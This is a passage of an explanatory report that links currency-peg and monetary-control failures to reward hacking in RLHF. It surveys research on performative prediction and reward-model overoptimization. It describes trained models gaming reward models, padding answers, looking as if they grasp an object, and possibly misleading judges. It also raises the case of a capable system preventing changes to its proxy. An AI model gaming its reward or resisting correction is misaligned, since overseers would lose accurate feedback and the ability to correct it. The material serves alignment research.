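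A pound at its floor offered traders something close to a one-way bet. Suppose a trader borrows £100 million on 16 September and sells it for 277.8 million marks. If the peg breaks and the pound falls to 2.61 marks, where it closed two days later, the trader can buy back the £100 million for 261 million marks and make a profit of £6.4 million. If the peg holds, the main cost is interest, which is about £200,000 for five days at 15% a year, even if the marks earn nothing. On those figures, the bet is profitable on average if the chance of a break is above about 3%.

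The trader could still lose money if the pound rebounded. The pound had risen to 2.8225 marks on 4 September, after the government said it would borrow foreign currency to defend it. A similar rise from the floor would have cost the trader about £1.6 million. With that risk included, the bet was worth making only if it had at least a 22% chance of success. By mid-September, few traders can have thought the chance was that low.

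Only extremely high interest rates could deter such a bet. On the same day, Sweden raised a key rate to 500% to defend its own peg. Borrowing for five days at that rate cost almost 7%, more than sellers of the pound made in two days. Few governments would impose such a rate on their own borrowers for long, and Sweden too let its currency float within a year.

### The day of 16 September

A week earlier the Bank of England's dealers had seen "no real pressure on sterling". Naef finds in the Bank's archives that the Bank spent only $788 million supporting the pound on 15 September. That evening news agencies carried remarks by Helmut Schlesinger, president of the German central bank, suggesting that a wider change of exchange rates would have been better than the previous weekend's devaluation of the Italian lira. The pound traded below its floor overnight, before London opened.

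The Bank spent over £1 billion before 9 am. At 11 am it raised its lending rate from 10% to 12%, and the selling continued. At 2.15 pm it announced a further rise to 15% for the next day. Selling slowed, but the pound stayed at its floor. The rise was meant to show resolve, but investors took it as a sign that the policy was nearly over. Share prices recovered because investors now expected a devaluation followed by lower interest rates. Just after 7.30 pm the chancellor, Norman Lamont, took Britain out of the ERM and cancelled the 15% rate. By 9.30 the next morning the rate was back at 10%.

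Naef puts the intervention on Black Wednesday at $22 billion, some 28 times the previous day's. GlobalCapital's *Old Money* gives $28 billion, and The Herald's *John Major's government hid cost of Black Wednesday* reports almost $40 billion for August and September combined. The $22 billion was only about a fortieth of a day's trading in the world's currency markets.

Naef puts much of the blame on Schlesinger. A statistical forecast based on German interest rates, the dollar and the pressure on other currencies suggests that the pound would still have struggled without the interview, but under far less pressure. The forecast can't show what traders would have done after the French vote, and ministers gave more weight to the underlying conflict. That October, the Treasury held that high German rates and low American ones had caused the tensions, and that speculation before the vote had brought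 them to a head (Hansard, 1992).

GlobalCapital names hedge funds and currency traders as the sellers and says that George Soros's funds alone made $1 billion. Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004), in *Does One Soros Make a Difference?*, examine in a mathematical model whether such a large trader matters. Give a peg a strength between 0 and 1, equal to the share of all possible selling that it takes to break it. Each trader has slightly imprecise information about that strength and must guess what the others will do. If t is the cost of attacking as a share of the gain from success, then:

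- many small traders, each acting alone, break any peg weaker than 1 − t;
- a single trader who controls all the selling and is well informed breaks almost any peg weaker than 1.

With t at 0.5, a crowd of small traders leaves half of these pegs standing because its members can't coordinate, a problem a single large trader doesn't have. A large trader also makes the small ones in the same market more aggressive, especially if they can see its position before they decide. In 1992, however, attacking was cheap. With t between 0.03 and 0.22, the range estimated above, the crowd alone would break pegs with a strength of up to 0.97 at the low end of t and 0.78 at the high end. On these figures, the pound could easily have fallen without Soros, though he may have hastened its fall.

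France held out against the same kind of attack. Between 17 and 25 September its central bank spent $35 billion, 50% more than Britain had spent. It also raised interest rates, and Germany publicly supported it. French voters had narrowly approved the treaty, and the attack faded. Over the next 23 trading days, the bank bought back its reserves at a small profit. The traders who sold francs were as quick and as well funded as those who had sold pounds, but they misjudged how far the French and German governments would go.

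An official estimate of Britain's loss on Black Wednesday took years to become public. In 1994 a minister told Parliament that no unambiguous estimate was possible, since the result depended on when the government rebuilt its reserves and at what price (Hansard 1994). The Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005), released under freedom of information law, put the loss at £3.3 billion as of February 1994. Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM* explains that officials compared the actual value of the reserves with what they would have been worth had the Bank not intervened. The Independent's *Britain's exit from ERM on Black Wednesday cost £4bn* reaches its higher total by adding £800 million of reserves lost between April and September.

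### Why the authorities gave up both rules

The authorities revised the corset before they abolished it. In 1974 they widened the lower penalty tiers, and in 1978 they set the base period in the past so that banks could not inflate the base. They could also have controlled the bill leak by counting bills, but the Bank of England argued that large companies would then issue bills without a bank's guarantee or lend to each other directly, which the authorities could not measure nearly as well. The bill leak was at least visible, and official figures for it appeared regularly from September 1979. The Bank doubted that any definition of money could avoid having close substitutes once controls applied to it. It also saw an argument for changing direct controls every few years, because new ways around them take time to set up, but banks would then prepare for each change.

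Refitting the pound's peg would have meant choosing a lower exchange rate and defending it. The Bank of England thought this impossible before the French vote, because nobody could tell what rate would last. Italy had devalued the lira by 7% on the weekend of 12–13 September, and it stopped defending the new rate on the 17th. Spain, Portugal and Ireland devalued and kept their pegs, but each devaluation gave traders a new rate to test. Hansard (1993) lists devaluations of 5% for the Spanish peseta on 16 September, 6% for the peseta and the Portuguese escudo in November, and 10% for the Irish punt the following February.

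Britain chose another proxy, and from then on it targeted inflation itself. The Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1993) says that price stability remained the objective but needed a new framework. An inflation target can fail in many ways, but it doesn't oblige the Bank to buy unlimited pounds at a price that traders think too high.

### Diffuse and concentrated responders

Set beside these two groups, the households and firms behind the Phillips curve look sluggish:

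| | Households and firms setting wages and prices | Banks under the corset | Currency traders in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How concentrated | Millions, none large enough to matter alone | 47 banks paying penalties at the peak | Hedge funds and other traders, some very large |
| Gain from defeating the rule | None | More lending without the penalty | About 6% in two days |
| Speed | Often years | Months | Hours |

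A shop gains nothing from shifting the Phillips curve. The banks gained from evading the controls, but their aim was to keep lending. The traders made their profit by breaking the rule.

The same firms can respond slowly in one setting and quickly in another. The Bank of England found that companies hardly changed their borrowing in the short run when interest rates rose. Yet they moved more than £2 billion into bills once their banks, which were trying to avoid penalties, offered an easy way to do it. The banks that exploited the corset thoroughly in 1980 had barely tested it in 1977, when they had little need to.

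AI models and currency traders therefore both differ from shopkeepers in incentive and ability. Early in training, a model may be a poor strategist that understands the reward model no better than a shopkeeper understands the Phillips curve. But every update favours a higher score, so the model never has a period of weak incentive like 1977, and its ability to find exploits can grow as training continues.

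## When repeated refitting converges, and when it does not

Whether repeated refitting converges depends on how strongly responders react to each correction, and theorists have worked out the threshold. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the question to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a widely read forecast changes what people do and so changes the outcome.

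In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can come true even if publishing it changes the outcome. Suppose a forecaster publishes a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, also between 0 and 1, varies continuously with it. On a plot of outcome against forecast, the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point the outcome equals the forecast. This proves only that such a forecast exists, and a forecaster who repeatedly publishes, observes the outcome and revises may never reach it.

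### The convergence theorem

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when revising does get there. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Let θ stand for the model's parameters. When the corrector puts a model into use, people respond, so the new data depend on θ. The corrector then refits, choosing the model with the lowest average loss on those data, where loss measures how badly a model fits:

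next θ = the θ with the lowest average loss on the data that the current θ produces

A stable point is a θ that this step leaves unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable point, from any starting point, if

ε < γ / β

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when θ changes by one unit. They measure the movement by the "earth mover's distance", the least average distance by which the data points would have to shift to turn the old distribution into the new one.
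- β, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model moves by one unit. It caps how hard a shift in the data can pull on the fit.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the minimum curvature of the loss. If it is high, the loss rises steeply away from the best fit, so the fit is hard to dislodge. (The Fed's learning rule used the same letter for its gain, which is unrelated.)

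If θ changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε. That pulls on the best fit with a force of at most εβ, against a resistance of γ, so the next best fit moves by at most εβ/γ. When this ratio is below 1, every round brings the model closer to the stable point:

distance after k rounds ≤ (εβ/γ)^k × starting distance

At a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to about a thousandth of its starting value. At 0.99, halving it can take 69 rounds. None of the theorem's conditions can be dropped. Perdomo and colleagues give examples where refitting never settles because the loss lacks minimum curvature, its slope can change abruptly, or ε reaches γ/β.

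### One responder or many

In an example made up for this report, each responder gives 2 if θ is below its personal threshold and 0 otherwise, and the corrector sets θ to the average response. Setting θ to the average minimizes squared error, for which γ and β are equal, so refitting converges if ε is below 1.

Suppose there are many responders, with thresholds spread evenly between −1 and 3. When θ is 0, three quarters of them have a higher threshold, so the average response is 1.5. In general,

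average response = 1.5 − 0.5θ

Changing θ by one unit moves the data by half a unit, so ε is 0.5. Starting from θ = 0, repeated refitting gives 1.5, then 0.75, then 1.125, and converges to 1.

If the crowd is replaced with a single responder whose threshold is 1, the crowd's average, refitting never converges. At θ = 0 the responder gives 2, so the corrector sets θ to 2. The responder then gives 0, so the corrector sets θ back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. There is no stable point, and no finite ε applies because a tiny change in θ near the threshold moves the response by 2. The corrector is wrong by 2 in every round, but would have been wrong by only 1 if it had left θ at 1.

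Smaller steps help only partly. If the corrector moves θ only a tenth of the way towards each new response, as the Fed's learning rule would with a gain of 0.1, θ ends up moving between about 0.9 and 1.1, but the responder still switches between 0 and 2.

Members of the crowd behave just as abruptly as the lone responder. They are easier to track because they switch at different points. Variety of other kinds can make matters worse, as Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) show in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*. In their setting, which is easiest to picture as lending, a lender accepts everyone whose score is at least θ and picks the most accurate θ. Applicants with higher scores are more likely to deserve a loan. Some applicants never change their scores. The others know θ exactly and raise their scores to reach it whenever the loan is worth the cost. Jagadeesan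 and colleagues prove that:

- if nobody games the score, or if everybody does, there is a locally stable threshold, roughly one that no small adjustment would improve on the data it produces;
- if the population is any mixture of the two groups, there is none, and refitting oscillates between the threshold that would be best without gaming and a higher one.

Even a tiny share of honest applicants removes the stable threshold. Applicants who game the system bunch exactly at the threshold, and the undeserving ones among them give the lender a reason to raise it. But raising it also shuts out more honest applicants who deserve loans, and eventually the lender does better by lowering it again.

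Jagadeesan and colleagues also show that a locally stable point does exist, even in mixed populations, if the population's combined response varies smoothly with the threshold. This happens, for example, if each gamer is slightly wrong about where the threshold is. Their result guarantees that the point exists, but not that refitting will reach it.

Real populations often respond smoothly to scoring rules. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to American credit scores in 2003, which showed no jump at 620, a common cutoff for the best loans. In a field experiment in Kenya, people who could see the exact scoring formula still responded erratically. New York's high school exit exams were an exception. Scores jumped at the pass mark because teachers who knew the cutoff raised students' marks to get them over it, and the jumps disappeared after grading reforms. A trained model is arguably more like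 those teachers than like the borrowers, because it gets a score for every answer it tries and controls the answer completely.

### Why a stable point need not be a good one

At a stable point, the corrector finds no reason in the data to change the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this situation to an echo chamber. An untried model might do better, but the corrector cannot learn this from the current model's data.

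Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and that every 10 points added to the forecast raise the true chance by 2 points. The stable forecast is 75%, which matches the true chance it produces. A forecast of 83% is wrong, since the true chance is then only 77%, but its average squared error is lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A recommendation system can do the same by pushing people's tastes towards whatever it predicts well.

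Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable point and the lowest-loss model are close together when responses are weak. The gap also depends on the kind of response. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, prove that refitting finds the lowest-loss model in a simple squared-error problem where θ moves only the average response. Refitting misses that model if θ affects the spread. For example, if each unit of θ adds 0.5 to the standard deviation and does not change the average, the stable point's loss is 25% above the minimum.

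They also show that refitting on the same number of observations each round never fully converges, even when the average response shifts only mildly. In the crowd example, a corrector that samples 100 responses a round would keep fluctuating around 1 by about 0.12. Increasing the sample size over time, or adding a growing penalty on moving far from the previous model, would fix this.

All these results measure a model by how well it predicts, but the corrector may want something else. In Sargent's example of a self-confirming equilibrium, the government accepts 5% inflation for no benefit, even though its forecasts are right on average.

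### Just above the limit

Refitting can fail even where a stable point is easy to find. Suppose the average response in the crowd example were 2.5 − 1.5θ. The stable point would still be 1, but refitting from 0 would give 2.5, −1.25 and 4.375, each further from 1 than the last. You could still find the stable point by plotting two of these responses against θ and drawing a line through them.

With many parameters there may be no such shortcut. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable point is, in the worst case, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the parameters, if the parameters have bounds. The paper also shows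 that, for any method that learns only by refitting and observing the result, the number of refits needed can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

These are worst cases, and particular problems may be much easier. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether the result covers standard strategic classification, in which people game a yes-or-no decision such as loan approval, and they suspect that this version may be easier. They also give an efficient method for problems extremely close to the limit. But the results rule out a cleverer search as a general remedy for refits that overshoot.

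### Who leads and who follows

The convergence theorem assumes that responders finish reacting before the corrector refits. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption and let both sides learn over time. They find that if one side is much faster, the slower side leads, in the game-theory sense that it commits first and the other side responds.

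If a spam filter stays in place for months, the filter leads and spammers adapt to it. But if it retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, and they do best by writing emails that will get past the retrained filter. Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-sharing drivers who exploited a pricing algorithm's fast reaction by logging off together, waiting for it to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logging back on.

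The corrector can still do better by following than by leading. Zrnic and colleagues analyse a linear regression in which responders can inflate their data up to some limit. With a limit of 2 and a true coefficient of 1, responders inflate by 2 if the corrector leads, and the corrector's loss beyond unavoidable noise is 0.4. If responders lead, they inflate by only 1, because they foresee that the corrector will trust the data less if they go further. The corrector's extra loss falls to 0.25, and the responders also gain more. Moving second is never worse in a game of pure conflict, but in other games either side may prefer to lead.

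Monetary policy is a case where the corrector should commit to a policy first rather than react quickly. In Sargent's example, a government that knows the true relationship between inflation and unemployment and commits to zero inflation before people form expectations gets zero inflation and 5% unemployment, for a loss (the sum of their squares) of 25. If it instead waits for expectations to form and then picks the best response, it gets 5% of each, for a loss of 50, because people foresee what it will do.

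In AI training, refitting more often moves the developer from leader to follower. In the version of the DeepMind experiment that fit the reward model only once, the developer was the leader and needed a reward model that could withstand the trained model's best response to it. The developer was much closer to being the follower in the version that refit most often. Ordinary training gives the trained model no direct incentive to manipulate the next refit, since only the current reward model scores it, but a model that understood the refitting schedule might do so anyway.

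### Working out the response in advance

Hennessy and Goodhart avoid the chase by calculating the manipulation before it happens. They start with clean data, from before anyone had a reason to manipulate, and assume that the corrector knows what manipulation costs. Then the corrector:

1. picks candidate coefficients for the prediction rule;
2. works out how people would manipulate their data if they faced those coefficients, and adds that manipulation to the clean data;
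3. chooses the coefficients that predict best after the manipulation.

Suppose a credit score gives 2 points for each unit of some figure, and inflating the figure by a units takes effort worth 2a² points. The best choice is to inflate by half a unit, which adds 1 point to the score and takes effort worth 0.5 points. The corrector can therefore make the scores accurate again by subtracting 1 point from everyone. People still manipulate, because anyone who stopped would lose 1 point and save only 0.5 points' worth of effort. Hennessy and Goodhart count this wasted effort against the method. If the effort depends on the size of the manipulation relative to the true figure, as it might in company accounts, the corrector has to lower the points given per unit instead.

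This is close to what Lucas wanted, a model of how people's decisions depend on the rule. It needs good estimates of how much effort manipulation takes. If manipulation in the example really took half the effort assumed, people would inflate by a full unit and add 2 points, and the corrector would remove only 1 of them. Nobody has such estimates for a trained model's exploits. Much of the effort goes into finding an exploit, and once training has found it, using it again takes almost none.

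### Rare large errors

A proxy can be accurate on average and still fail when someone selects hard on it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write

proxy = goal + error

and ask what happens to the goal as selection keeps only the cases with the highest proxy. The answer depends on how common very large errors are:

| Errors | Goal | Effect of selecting harder |
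|---|---|---|
| Normal, so very large errors are extremely rare | Normal | The goal keeps improving, though the proxy slowly becomes less informative |
| Exponential, so large errors are less rare | Between 0 and 1 | The goal improves and then levels off |
| Power law, so huge errors turn up now and then | Between 0 and 1 | The goal improves, then falls back to its average without selection |

Power-law errors can be so large that a high proxy score gives almost no information about the goal. If the goal cannot exceed 1 and the proxy is 50, for example, at least 49 of that is error. For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. With a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

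Matters are worse if the largest errors occur with the worst outcomes. The expected value of the goal can then fall without limit as selection gets stricter, even if the error has a mean of zero and the same small variance at every level of the goal. In a toy simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang chose among 100,000 recommendation algorithms using a measure that underestimated how habit-forming the content was. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with user satisfaction, but the algorithm it ranked highest scored 986 on satisfaction, compared with 56,539 for the best one available.

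Refitting on a sample tends to miss rare errors. If a reward model hugely overrates one answer in 100,000, a batch of 10,000 judged answers has about a 10% chance of containing one. Training that tries millions of answers will almost certainly find and reinforce some. The exploit then fills the next batch, where judges can see it and the developer can correct the reward model, so refitting can still work, but only after the exploit has done harm.

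### Assumptions that a capable model breaks

The convergence theorem does not strictly apply to reward models, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. The theorem is still a useful guide to what can go wrong, and several of its assumptions are less likely to hold when a model is good at finding exploits.

Convergence depends most on small corrections producing small responses. Suppose a trained model has learned two exploits that yield almost the same reward. A slight cut in the reward for one can move the model entirely to the other, much like the lone responder crossing its threshold. Developers often penalize a model for drifting far from its starting point, which makes its responses more gradual, and ordinary training also moves in small steps. But more gradual responses also slow the learning of whatever the reward model gets right.

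The theory also assumes that the same model or proxy produces the same data whenever the corrector uses it, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call "stateless". Training is not stateless, because a model that has learned an exploit retains it after the developer patches the reward model. Restoring last month's reward model will not bring back last month's behaviour unless the developer also restores last month's trained model.

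A further assumption is that the data record outcomes accurately. In the credit example, the lender eventually learns who repaid. In RLHF, the outcome is a person's judgement of an answer, and the trained model can influence that judgement by writing answers that look better than they are. Refitting may then converge to a reward model that accurately predicts which answers impress the judges, rather than which answers are good.

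### When regular correction does work

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) reach a more hopeful result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* because they require only that each correction leave people better off than before, not that refitting converge.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people care about several attributes of the world, and a robot optimizes a proxy that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so getting more of one attribute eventually means getting less of another. One example is a recommendation system whose attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives 5 of each, or 20 in total. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, added together, the system pushes those two to about 7.1 each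 and leaves nothing for the others, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under fairly general conditions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually leads to a bad outcome, and to an arbitrarily bad one if the neglected attributes can fall far enough.

Regular correction can prevent this. At each step the corrector should build the proxy from the attributes that currently yield the most value per unit of resource. In the example those are the scarcest, since an attribute at 2 yields three times as much as one at 6. As the robot raises them, others become scarcer, and the corrector changes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell guarantee an improvement at every step, until the most valuable attributes outnumber the places in the proxy and tie, if:

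- the corrector can see the state of every attribute, including those left out of the proxy;
- the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up other attributes only as far as the proxy requires;
- the robot changes the world slowly enough that the choice of attributes is still right when the next correction comes;
- the robot does not hinder the correction.

The speed condition makes the argument for continual correction precise. It depends on the robot's speed multiplied by the time between corrections, so a developer who corrects twice as often can let the system move twice as fast. Developers control both numbers during training, but no central bank controls both in its economy.

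Efficiency is harder to ensure. A chatbot that pads its answers to score higher wastes the reader's time, even though a shorter answer might have scored as well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that without the efficiency condition, the best guaranteed result comes from switching the robot off at once.

Observing every attribute is even harder. Developers often leave an attribute out of a proxy because they cannot measure it, as with community well-being in the recommendation example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the robot leaves the corrector free to change its proxy, but a capable system pursuing its current proxy would score higher on that proxy by preventing the change.

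## A reward model retrained over four rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, is the AI experiment closest to a central bank re-estimating its model. It refits a reward model over four rounds. The researchers could see at every stage how far the reward model's scores had strayed from the goal, because they replaced the human judges with a "gold" model of 7 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The model trained on the rewards has 410 million parameters, and the reward models, which have to imitate the gold model, have only 70 or 160 million.

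A round goes as follows:

1. The latest trained model writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model picks the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers fit a new reward model to these choices, either alone or together with those from earlier rounds.
4. They run 6,000 steps of training against the new reward model.
5. Every 300 steps, the reward model and the gold model both score answers to 2,000 instructions kept out of training.

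They tried several versions of this loop, usually with eight random seeds each (one version had only four).

They also measured how far training had moved the model from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely an answer written by the trained model has become since training began, averaged over many answers and measured in nats. The longest answers in the experiment have 256 tokens (words or parts of words). At that length, 200 nats means that each token has become, on average, a little more than twice as likely.

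### Results over four rounds

With a single round, the gold score collapses once the trained model is more than about 200 nats from its start, and it ends up below zero. By the fourth round, the versions that restart from the original model keep a positive gold score even at large distances. (Only differences between such scores mean anything, so the size of the fall matters more than the sign.)

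In the version with the best results, the gap between the reward model's average score and the gold model's narrows from round to round, and the gold score at a given distance improves. In most versions the gains flatten after three rounds. Some overoptimization remains after the fourth round in every version.

The averages make the reward model look better than it is. When Wolf and colleagues compared the two models' full score distributions, they found that the distributions first became more alike and then diverged again as training continued. This happened in every round, and fastest in the first. Retraining the reward model therefore let training go further before the reward model became unreliable, but did not remove the limit.

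### A formula for the gain from refitting

An earlier study had predicted diminishing returns. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the same kind of set-up with a 6-billion-parameter gold model and reward models that they never refitted. They found that the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. If α is 1 and β is 0.3, the gold score peaks at about 3.1 when d is 10.3 (a KL divergence of about 106 nats) and falls back to zero when d is 28. In their experiments β was smaller for larger reward models, which moves the peak to a larger d.

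Gao and colleagues then worked out what refitting should do. If training covers the same total distance in k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, the final score rises by

β × d × ln k

In the invented example, one stage gives 3.1, two give 5.2, three give 6.5 and four give 7.4. Each extra stage helps less than the last, much as Wolf and colleagues later observed. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same across stages, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail if the stages became very short. Refitting doesn't change α, so it doesn't change the loss due to plain noise in the reward model.

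The formula also assumes that each stage starts where the previous one ended, and starting there turned out to be the riskiest way to run the loop.

### What to keep between rounds

Wolf and colleagues got the best results by keeping every comparison from every round. Using only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all the rounds, worked less well but still much better than a single round.

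Some of the advantage may come from having more data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A reward model in the later experiment had 1,000 comparisons in the first round and, if the researchers kept those from earlier rounds, 4,000 in the fourth. But the versions that held the number constant improved too, so judgements of the current answers from the model being trained also help.

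Bai and colleagues had tested this with real people. They trained one model using about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. They trained a second using the same number of comparisons, split equally among answers from early models, answers filtered with a reward model, and answers from models produced by their regular updates. With all other settings equal, crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

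The Fed's constant gain discards old data in case the economy has changed. There was no such reason to discard data in this experiment, because the gold model's standards never change. Only the answers differ between rounds, so a comparison it made in the first round is still correct in the fourth. A developer whose users' tastes shift, or who revises its own idea of a good answer, would have a problem more like the Fed's, because old comparisons could become misleading.

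The other choice is where to start the trained model in each round. Restarting from the original model was the most robust option. When the researchers continued from the previous round's model, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. When they combined data the same way but restarted each time, results improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference to long training, which they say makes the model's answers less varied and so leaves the algorithm little to select from. They also tried starting each round from a point between the previous round's starting and final models. Average results then improved steadily, but runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

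An economy is always like the model that continues training rather than restarting, because people carry their expectations and habits from one policy to the next. The cause of the failure is different, since nothing suggests that the public's responses narrow as the model's do. But the best result in this study depends on restarting the model, and no central bank can restart an economy. Restarting also limits how far the model can improve, because each round discards what it learned in the last one.

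Continuing might still work if each round stopped before the gold score peaked, as short stages do in Gao and colleagues' formula. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps regardless, and conclude that early stopping matters most for versions that do not restart. But to stop at the right moment, a developer has to know roughly where the peak is.

Nie and colleagues report that the twelfth version of Meta's model for chatting with AI characters looked like a great success according to the reward model trained to predict people's choices. On conversations from the public, the reward model scored the new version's answers above the old version's 70.7% of the time, when 50–65% was normal. On internal test conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. In the trial with real users, one measure of engagement hardly moved and the other fell by 2.9%. Meta has since treated anything above 65% as a warning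 and aimed for about 60%, and engagement rose again with later versions. Meta trained each version from the same Llama 3.1 model, so the next version did not start from the bad one.

### Updating the reward model during training

Recent experiments update the reward model during training instead of between rounds. *Cooper* (2025) tested this on mathematics problems. With a fixed reward model, training failed around step 120, when the trained model's accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% while its reward jumped to nearly the maximum. When the reward model was updated during training, the reward stayed around half the maximum and accuracy finished at 58.05%. Updating the reward model therefore mainly prevented a loss, since accuracy had also reached about 58% with the fixed one. *CoRe* (2026) applies the same idea to video generation, where training against a fixed reward model raised the reward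 while image quality declined. Its reward model learns continually from the generator's current output.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) repeats Wolf and colleagues' loop with an unwanted bias in the preference data. In the early rounds, training spread the bias to almost every answer. Later rounds suppressed the bias but lost some of the improvement in quality. Once nearly all answers were biased, most new pairs had the bias on both sides, so they gave the reward model no reason to favour it. Adding these pairs to the old data diluted the evidence that had taught the reward model to favour the bias. The bias faded because of this dilution, not because the judge, GPT-4.1, had learned to mark it down.

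Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model built on psychologists' preferences. The counsellor model's replies on a separate counselling test got better and then worse, while its reward kept rising. By the end, about 60% of the replies began with "Okay", up from almost none.

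The researchers listed the exploits and built about 15,000 pairs of replies, in which the preferred reply contained none of the exploits and the rejected reply contained at least one. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so examples, refitted the reward model and trained the model against it again. The model exploited the new reward model too, mostly in different ways. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary test data had hardly changed, at 78.6% compared with 78.5%, so that figure did not show how easily the model could exploit it.

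This is consistent with Wolf and colleagues, because Baldo and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the new answers. They chose the preferred replies from those the old reward model already scored highly, so they corrected only the errors they had found. The gold model instead scores whatever the trained model is now writing, including exploits nobody has noticed.

The paper's own remedy leaves the reward model unchanged. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward, and may write one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every reply against the current list of penalties. With these penalties, the counselling score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. Without them, it peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.39. The language model that wrote the penalties also gave these scores, but a different language model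 ranked the two methods in the same order. The method can catch only habits that have already appeared in the replies and that the language model recognizes as bad.

Refitting can fail even when the reward model is fitted to perfectly accurate values. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) simulated a trained model searching for the best point in a ten-dimensional space in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They refitted a small reward model on the true values of the trained model's 50 most recent tries. The trained model headed towards the best point and then drifted away. This was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values, because correcting it in one place then left it wrong in another. A larger reward model often helped substantially. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, too, the 160-million-parameter reward models consistently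 gave better results than the smaller ones.

Gauthier and colleagues blame ordinary training for ignoring the next refit. In their analysis, a model trained to account for the refit would avoid overrated answers, because the refit would lower their scores. They added a correction of this kind to a 1-billion-parameter language model and had another model judge its answers against those of the ordinary version. Excluding ties, the corrected version won 63% of comparisons when the correction could draw on the judge's own preferences, and 55% when it could not.

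The argument assumes that the judge is truthful. If the trained model can mislead the judge, the same foresight would favour misleading answers, because they would keep their high scores after the refit.

### A judge that cannot be fooled

Wolf and colleagues' gold model cannot be wrong within the experiment, because its score defines the goal. If it gave a high score to an answer that people would find useless, the experiment would count that answer as good, so the results do not show whether its scores match what people want. The study tests whether a small model can learn to imitate this larger one while a third model exploits the small model's mistakes. It largely can, given enough rounds.

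Gao and colleagues made this point about their own gold model. Human judges sometimes choose what only looks right. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

The gold model is also always available. Scoring 2,000 answers every 300 steps comes to 40,000 scores a round, against the 1,000 new comparisons used for refitting. These scores let the researchers see each overoptimized run as it happened. The Fed gets one inflation figure a month, and only for the policy it followed. A developer that relies on people for scoring can either check a small sample often or check thoroughly now and then.

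Bai and colleagues tried a check that took less work. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, and trained against only one of the models. The two models' scores agreed at first, but the unused model later gave lower ones. Such a gap is a useful warning, but the check fails if both halves contain the same human error.

Judging also gets harder as the answers improve. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of pairs from their early models, 70% from the filtered models and 67% from the regularly updated ones. The gold model avoids this problem because it gives every answer a definite score, however subtle the difference between two answers.

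Sometimes the problem is the question the judges were asked. To make their models harmless, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two answers. The data showed what to avoid but gave no examples of a very good reply to a harmful request. Some early models learned to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Collecting more judgments on the same question would not have fixed this, and the researchers concluded that they should ask crowdworkers to pick the best reply instead.

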